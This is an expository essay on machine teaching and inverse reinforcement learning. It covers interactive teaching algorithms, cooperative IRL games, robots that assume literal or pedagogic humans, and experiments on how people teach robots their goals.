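Class teaching and feature teaching both require the teacher to know a great deal about each learner. Melo and Lopes say that this may be unrealistic when the learners are people, and suggest interaction as a remedy. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues had already studied interactive teaching of a single IRL learner in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), comparing a teacher who knows everything about the learner with one who knows very little.

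The fully informed teacher knows the learner's current reward weights and how each demonstration will change them, and picks the demonstration that brings the weights closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations this teacher needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss. One condition is that good enough demonstrations are always available.

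Their other teacher does not know the learning rule and estimates the learner's behaviour by testing it. In their driving simulation, the teacher had the learner drive five times from each of 40 starting points, 200 drives in all, and repeated this test after every five demonstrations. The teacher then demonstrated the drive on which the learner's estimated behaviour fell furthest short in reward.

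Zayanov and colleagues consider so much testing impractical and allow the teacher just one trajectory per round. Each round of their method has five steps:

1. The teacher chooses a starting state.
2. The learner acts from that state, and the teacher observes the trajectory.
3. The teacher updates its estimate of the learner's reward and policy.
4. The teacher gives a demonstration.
5. The learner updates its reward and policy, in a way that the teacher does not know.

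To choose the starting state, the teacher draws 5,000 possible sets of reward weights and calculates how well each would explain the learner's past behaviour. Recent behaviour counts for more because the learner changes after every lesson. Each trajectory has 0.4 times the weight of the next one, so the fourth most recent counts for about 6% as much as the latest. For each possible starting state, the teacher then uses value at risk to measure how wrong its current estimate of the learner's policy could be. Value at risk here is the loss that the true error will stay below with 95% probability. The learner starts from the state where this value is highest.

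To interpret the new trajectory, the teacher assumes that the learner usually chooses actions that are good according to its own reward. It starts from its previous estimate of the weights and adjusts them in 100 small steps. The weight for grass goes up if the learner drove over more grass than the estimate predicted, and the weight for cars goes down if it met fewer cars than predicted. The calculation uses only the latest trajectory, though the previous estimate still carries some information from earlier ones.

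Finally, the teacher picks a demonstration that is hard for the learner but natural for an expert. For each candidate trajectory, it multiplies the following ratio over all the steps:

π\*(a|s) / π̂(a|s)

The numerator is the probability that an expert would take the action, and the denominator is the teacher's estimate of the probability that the learner would. For a two-step trajectory, if the expert would take each action with probability 0.9 but the learner only with probability 0.3, the score is 9. If the learner behaves like the expert, the score is 1. Zayanov and colleagues took this rule from earlier work by Gaurav Yengera and colleagues.

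The first two calculations reverse the roles in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009), where the learner chose the states in which an expert should demonstrate. The learner kept a probability distribution over possible rewards and asked about the state where the actions they implied differed most. It compared actions because uncertainty about the reward does not matter in a state where every plausible reward leads to the same action. In the newer method, the teacher asks the questions and infers the learner's reward. This is harder because the learner's reward changes every round, while the expert's reward in the 2009 paper stayed fixed.

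### The driving test

Zayanov and colleagues tested the method on a version of the 2019 driving task. It has 40 separate two-lane roads, each ten steps long, with obstacles such as stones, grass, other cars and pedestrians. The penalty is 0.5 for driving over grass and 10 for hitting a pedestrian. The simulated learner started with random weights. Unlike the learner the teacher assumed, it scored each action only by the features of the next square, without planning further ahead, and changed its weights to make the demonstrated actions more likely. The test therefore included only one kind of learner mismatch.

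The table gives the average number of rounds, over 16 runs, before the learner's loss fell to each level. A loss of 0.5 is the same as driving over one extra square of grass per trip.

| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Full method, but with random starting states | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Full method | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Exact knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

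Choosing the starting state helped most early on, when it cut the rounds needed from 13 to 8. At the strictest threshold it saved only three rounds out of 49, and the table gives no margins of error, so this difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over random teaching at that threshold came from estimating the learner's reward and choosing demonstrations to suit it.

Zayanov and colleagues also tried a teacher that used the standard versions of the same tools, which treat all of the learner's trajectories as if its reward had never changed. This teacher did well for the first six rounds but then fell behind. Using outdated evidence about the learner, it needed 102 rounds to reach a loss of 0.5, more than a teacher that used no evidence and chose demonstrations at random. The researchers left out SCOT because Yengera and colleagues had found it no better than random teaching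 on this task.

Counting rounds leaves out the learner's effort. The learner drives once for the teacher in each round of the full method, but not in random teaching. If a learner's drive counts the same as a demonstration, the full method needs 16, 38 and 92 drives in total to reach the three levels, compared with 16, 36 and 96 for random teaching, so its advantage almost disappears. The advantage remains if demonstrations are harder to obtain than learner drives, as when an expert's time is scarce. A human learner might also improve by practising, but in this simulation the learner gains nothing from its own drives.

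The teacher also has advantages that it would lack with a real student. It knows which features the learner perceives, and it assumes that the learner's reward is a weighted sum of them. Kamalaruban and colleagues showed how this assumption about the reward can fail. They tried to teach such a learner to use a certain lane except where police were present. The learner could not represent the exception, so it made no progress on roads with police. Their teacher kept returning to those roads because the learner did worst there, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. The rule used by Zayanov and colleagues could fail in a similar way, since it favours whatever the learner finds hard.

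The teacher also cannot tell for certain when to stop, because it never sees the learner's actual policy, which the experiment used to measure the loss. Zayanov and colleagues have not proved that their method always brings the learner to the target. They suggest that the teacher could consider how uncertain its estimate is when choosing a demonstration. They also suggest a better way to discount old evidence. A lesson about grass may not change how the learner behaves around pedestrians, so the teacher could keep relying on what it saw earlier on the roads with pedestrians.

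## What this work says about people who teach machines their goals

In Melo's studies of machine teaching, a program knows the target and teaches it to a learner. In assistive reward learning, the teacher is instead a person who knows what they want, and a machine has to learn it from them in order to help. The machine can still be an IRL learner, but the person cannot calculate the best demonstration.

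Melo has also worked on machines that learn from people. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), written with Lopes, continues their 2009 work on learners that ask for the demonstrations they need. But he does not appear to have written about value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. In INESC-ID's interview *Francisco S. Melo* (2021), he listed the challenges of machine learning as its need for data and computing power, models that are hard to interpret, bias, and results that are hard to reproduce. Applying his results on teaching to assistive machines is therefore an interpretation, and it rests mostly on connections made by other researchers.

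### A game in which it pays to teach

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) connected optimal teaching with value alignment. They object that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people simply do the task well. A robot that watches someone make coffee efficiently does not learn much. It would learn more from seeing where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

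Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human act. Neither player is rewarded directly for teaching or learning, so the human teaches only when a better-informed robot will increase their shared reward. In machine teaching, by contrast, the objective is efficient learning.

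Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm as an approximate policy for the human in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Unlike an ideal policy, it reduces uncertainty about the reward even where that would not change the robot's behaviour. It also shows only optimal paths, choosing where they start, whereas the human in CIRL may do the task slightly worse to teach the robot more about the reward.

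A small example shows when this is worthwhile. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items. The robot sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Its best choice is the one with the highest reward at the average of the θ values that remain plausible.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert acting alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes the human is acting this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. The total reward is 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51, because the human gives up 0.02 and the robot earns 4.1 more.

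Starting with two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), starting with two paperclips gives 92θ, and starting with one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert would choose one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always best, but the gain from departing from them is small. If all values of θ are equally likely, the human's choice changes in about 11% of cases, and the average total rises from 69 to about 69.3. The robot doesn't need to know that the human is teaching, because its best reply to each of the three choices is the same either way.

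Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task. The human steers for the first half of the game, and then the robot starts from a random place and acts alone. An expert goes straight to the area with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. The instructive teacher picks the trajectory τ that maximizes

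φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) contains the feature totals along the trajectory, φ_θ contains the average totals the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to match them. In the illustrated example, this teacher visits both areas of high reward. Over 500 random rewards, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, with either 3 or 10 features.

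Melo's closest work to this topic is on legible behaviour, which makes an agent's goal easy for an observer to infer. In *Guess what I'm doing*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022) developed a method for computing legible policies when actions have uncertain outcomes. They also used these policies as demonstrations for an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learner.

### Robots that expect to be taught

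A human can communicate more to a robot that expects instructive behaviour. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies this in a cooking game. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). On each turn, the human and the robot can each add one ingredient or do nothing, and they earn a reward only if they make the dish the human wants.

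A human who ignores the robot's uncertainty may start with bread, which fits both recipes. In the CIRL solution, the human starts with tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. In games with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the CIRL solution always produced the right dish, while the IRL solution failed up to half the time.

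Malik and colleagues could solve these larger games because their method calculates the human's best action directly, whereas earlier methods considered every possible rule for assigning actions to recipes. This works because the human knows the recipe and the planner can use the robot's planned responses. With three recipes, it cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

The human in these games is a simulation that teaches exactly as the robot expects. Malik and colleagues varied this simulated human in a game with four recipes. The human and robot succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught, about 70% when the human behaved as in ordinary IRL, and about 40% when the human also made random errors. In a pilot study with real people, which they call very preliminary, they found some signs that people do teach a robot in this way.

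*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) built random errors into the robot's model of the human from the start. In a similar game with four recipes and a mildly error-prone human, CIRL succeeded 97% of the time and IRL 46%. With a very error-prone human, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

Their solution requires the human to know what the robot currently believes. They acknowledge that a person cannot observe this directly, but assume that the person can infer it from the robot's behaviour. The teacher in Zayanov, Melo and Lopes's work needs heavy computation for the same kind of inference. The human and the robot must also share a convention. If a person can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, the blue button could just as well mean the red object and the red button the blue one, provided both sides use the same code.

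### How people teach

Besides testing their algorithm, Cakmak and Lopes studied 80 people recruited online, who each taught a robot one of the four navigation tasks. Half received a written hint, based on the algorithm, to show all types of terrain and to start where the alternatives are also good options. Participants only had to choose starting points, because the program drew the optimal path from each square they clicked.

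Only 5 of the 40 people without the hint chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of the 40 who had it. The table also shows the average share of possible rewards that the demonstrations failed to rule out.

| Task | Optimal teachers, no hint | Optimal teachers, hint | Share left, no hint | Share left, hint | Lowest share possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, equal terrain costs | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
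| One goal, unequal terrain costs | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two equal goals | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| Two unequal goals | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

The reduction in the share left is statistically significant only in the second task. Cakmak and Lopes write that it was the third, but they report p-values below 0.05 for the second and of 0.07 for the third. They did not test the overall rise from 5 to 17, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.005. Even with the hint, most people missed the optimum. Some assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, some started very close to the goal, and some gave too few demonstrations.

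People change their behaviour when they know that someone is learning from it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) compared people who simply did a task with people who were showing it to someone else. In one experiment, 60 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Those who were showing more often took a route that made their goal clear early, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it. They took such a route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

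In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. People showing the task walked over safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, which the learner already knew to be safe. They also went back and forth between safe colours, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. These detours lost them no points, and both groups scored about the same. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes expert demonstrations, learned the rewards better from people showing the task than from those just doing it.

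The demonstrators believed that another person would learn from them, so the experiment does not show that they would do the same for a robot. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers some evidence about machine learners. Its method needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from real users than from a simulation that chose demonstrations at random. This is probably because the users chose informative ones, but the study did not test that explanation. However, 14% of the users' demonstrations in a grid task and 8% in a driving task were suboptimal.

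### When the robot misreads the person

If people sometimes teach and sometimes just do the task, a robot has to decide how to interpret their actions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared a literal robot, which treats those actions as an expert demonstration, with a pedagogic robot, which treats them as an instructive one.

Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with yes and no equally likely. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always uses the grass. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero, and if the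 person wasn't teaching, it may be certain of something false. The opposite mistake does less harm. When a teacher stays on the pavement because grass is forbidden, the literal robot still gives the right answer a probability of two thirds.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where human and robot share a payoff. If U is the payoff for a given human and robot, then

U(instructive, pedagogic) ≥ U(instructive, literal) ≥ U(expert, literal) ≥ U(expert, pedagogic)

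The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it expects. The middle one holds because instructive behaviour is, by definition, at least as good as expert behaviour when the robot is literal. A robot that wrongly expects teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly expects expert behaviour. This is the counterpart of learner mismatch, because here the learner has the wrong model of the teacher.

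They then tested both robots on data from the coloured-tile experiment. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the theorem predicts. The literal robot also did slightly better with people who were teaching, though not significantly, whereas the pedagogic robot had been clearly better in simulations with ideal teachers.

Part of the explanation is that people vary, as the model of instructive behaviour was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This variation was not enough to explain the result, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

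Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help. Milli and Dragan proved that such a model can even be worse for inferring the reward, because it may go wrong on the few actions that distinguish one reward from another. In their example, the worse predictor assigns the true targets a likelihood of 4/27 and the better one 1/8. The paper prints 8/81 instead of 4/27, which would reverse the conclusion. They suggest making robots easier to teach rather than having them rely on subtle assumptions about their teachers.

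### Helping people to teach

Training the person is another option. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 people teach a robot arm by rating eight of its movements with a slider. The learner has eight numbers to estimate, so its teaching dimension is eight. During training, half the people saw the ideal rating next to their own, and the other half practised without it.

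On the training task, reaching a point, the guided group's rating errors fell by 83% and the errors in the robot's path fell by 89%. The control group did not improve significantly. On a new task, reaching a line, the guided group's rating errors fell by 64%. The paper's abstract reports a 70% improvement in what the robot learned on the new task, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

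The evidence on ratings is also weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻¹³ from a Wilcoxon test, but that test cannot produce values that small with ten people per group. They probably treated all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave eight.

The training also assumes that the program already has the right reward. One movement that took the arm straight to the target received the lowest rating because the ideal reward penalized large movements. Participants learned to rate movements the same way, so someone who preferred a fast arm would have learned to rate against their own preference. The method therefore suits shared technical standards better than personal goals.

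In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, accepted for a conference in May 2027, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) instead have the robot tell the teacher what it has understood. The teacher shows the robot two arrangements of objects and says which is better. This can be faster than letting the robot ask about pairs, because only the teacher knows the target.

The teacher loses this advantage if their idea of what the robot believes is out of date. For example, one family member might teach a robot where the mug goes without knowing that another did so yesterday. To prevent this, the robot shows the teacher its own pair of arrangements before each turn and marks the one it believes is better. It chooses the pair that best corrects what it thinks the teacher gets wrong about its beliefs. The robot is then also doing machine teaching, because it is choosing examples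 to teach the person what it believes.

In simulations where four teachers took turns, the number of rounds needed was proportional to the number of features in the reward. Robots that asked their own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature, and teachers with perfect knowledge of the robot needed 0.8. Teachers who missed each other's lessons needed 1.1, or 0.95 when the robot made corrections.

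In one study, 101 people taught a robot to set a table, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final estimate of the reward was better with corrections than with no statements, but the effect was small, at 0.30 standard deviations. The estimate was also 0.24 standard deviations better with corrections than with a simpler statement of the robot's average belief. The reward gained during participants' own turns was also higher with corrections than with no statements, but not significantly different from the reward gained with the simpler statement.

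### What carries over from Melo's results

Mirenzi and Admoni cite the 2018 paper by Melo, Guerra and Lopes for the finding that interaction makes it possible to teach an unknown learner in finite time. That holds exactly only under ideal conditions, but in practice a teacher should still expect to be wrong about the learner and check its state between examples. Some people already do this with robots. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), a study of how people choose to teach robots, found that people give feedback, corrections, demonstrations and information, but sometimes deliberately leave the robot alone, partly to test whether it has learned.

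The learner's state is harder to read here than in the rent experiment, where it was a single number that the student could type. A machine could report its estimate without the noise in human answers, but a reward with many features is too much for one answer. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, the closest equivalent to the student's guess was a statement of the robot's average belief. This helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more, so the robot had to select what to report.

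The exact choice of examples does not carry over to human teachers either. Melo's interactive teacher calculates how far each example should overshoot, and people cannot be expected to do this for a reward with many features. Cakmak and Lopes's results suggest that giving people a short explanation of what makes an example informative can replace part of the calculation.

The largest difference is that Melo's teacher knows the target exactly. Interaction cannot correct an error in the target. If the rent teacher believes the average is 1,050 dollars when it is 1,000, the interaction brings the student to 1,050, and further questions only make that outcome more certain. A tutor can check the answer in a book, but someone teaching a robot what they want has nothing to check against, and may discover what they want only when they see the robot do something else. CIRL also assumes that the human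 knows θ. The experiments of Cakmak and Lopes, Ho and colleagues, and Mirenzi and Admoni all gave participants the target in advance, so they measured how well people communicate a goal, not how well people know their own goals.
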